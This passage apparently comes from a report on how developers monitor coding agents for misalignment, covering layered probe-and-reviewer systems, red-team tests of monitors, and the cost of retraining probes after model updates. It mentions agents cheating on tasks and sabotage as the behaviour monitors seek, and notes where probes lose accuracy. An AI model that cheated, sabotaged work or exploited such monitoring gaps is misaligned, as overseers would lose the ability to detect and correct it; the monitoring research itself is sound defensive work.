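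OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) is closer to the monitoring of coding agents because it concerns the company's internal use of its own models. It describes a system whose first layer is activation probes, followed by a reviewer model, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation and a human response. The order resembles a cascade, in which the detector that needs the least compute is applied most widely. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its internal traffic and has people try to defeat the monitors. The use of probes in this system suggests that the company finds them practical, but it doesn't show how much sabotage they catch.

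Both companies own the weights of the models they monitor. A provider that rents out a closed-weight agent could give business customers an alarm score without exposing the hidden states, but the customers would have to trust the provider's threshold and testing. Otherwise, they would have to probe a separate reviewer model whose hidden states they can access.

Ravulapalli and Chadha found that an outdated probe can lose accuracy, so after a model update the developer has to retrain the probe, choose the layer again and reset the threshold. A text monitor also needs retesting, but it can usually keep running in the meantime because it reads text rather than activations.

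The cost of retraining a monitor for a new model depends on whether the labels can be reused and how long the inputs are. A developer can run the labelled transcripts in FIBS through the new model and save its hidden states. HackTrace's labels describe one agent's cheating, so a new agent that cheats differently would require new runs and new labels. Kramár and colleagues found that training an attention probe directly on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. With better ways of combining token scores, training on short prompts alone gave similar accuracy.

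A probe on a separate reviewer avoids part of this problem because the reviewer can stay the same when the agent changes. The new agent may still write code in a different style or make different mistakes, so the developer has to recheck the probe's false alarms and misses on that agent's work.
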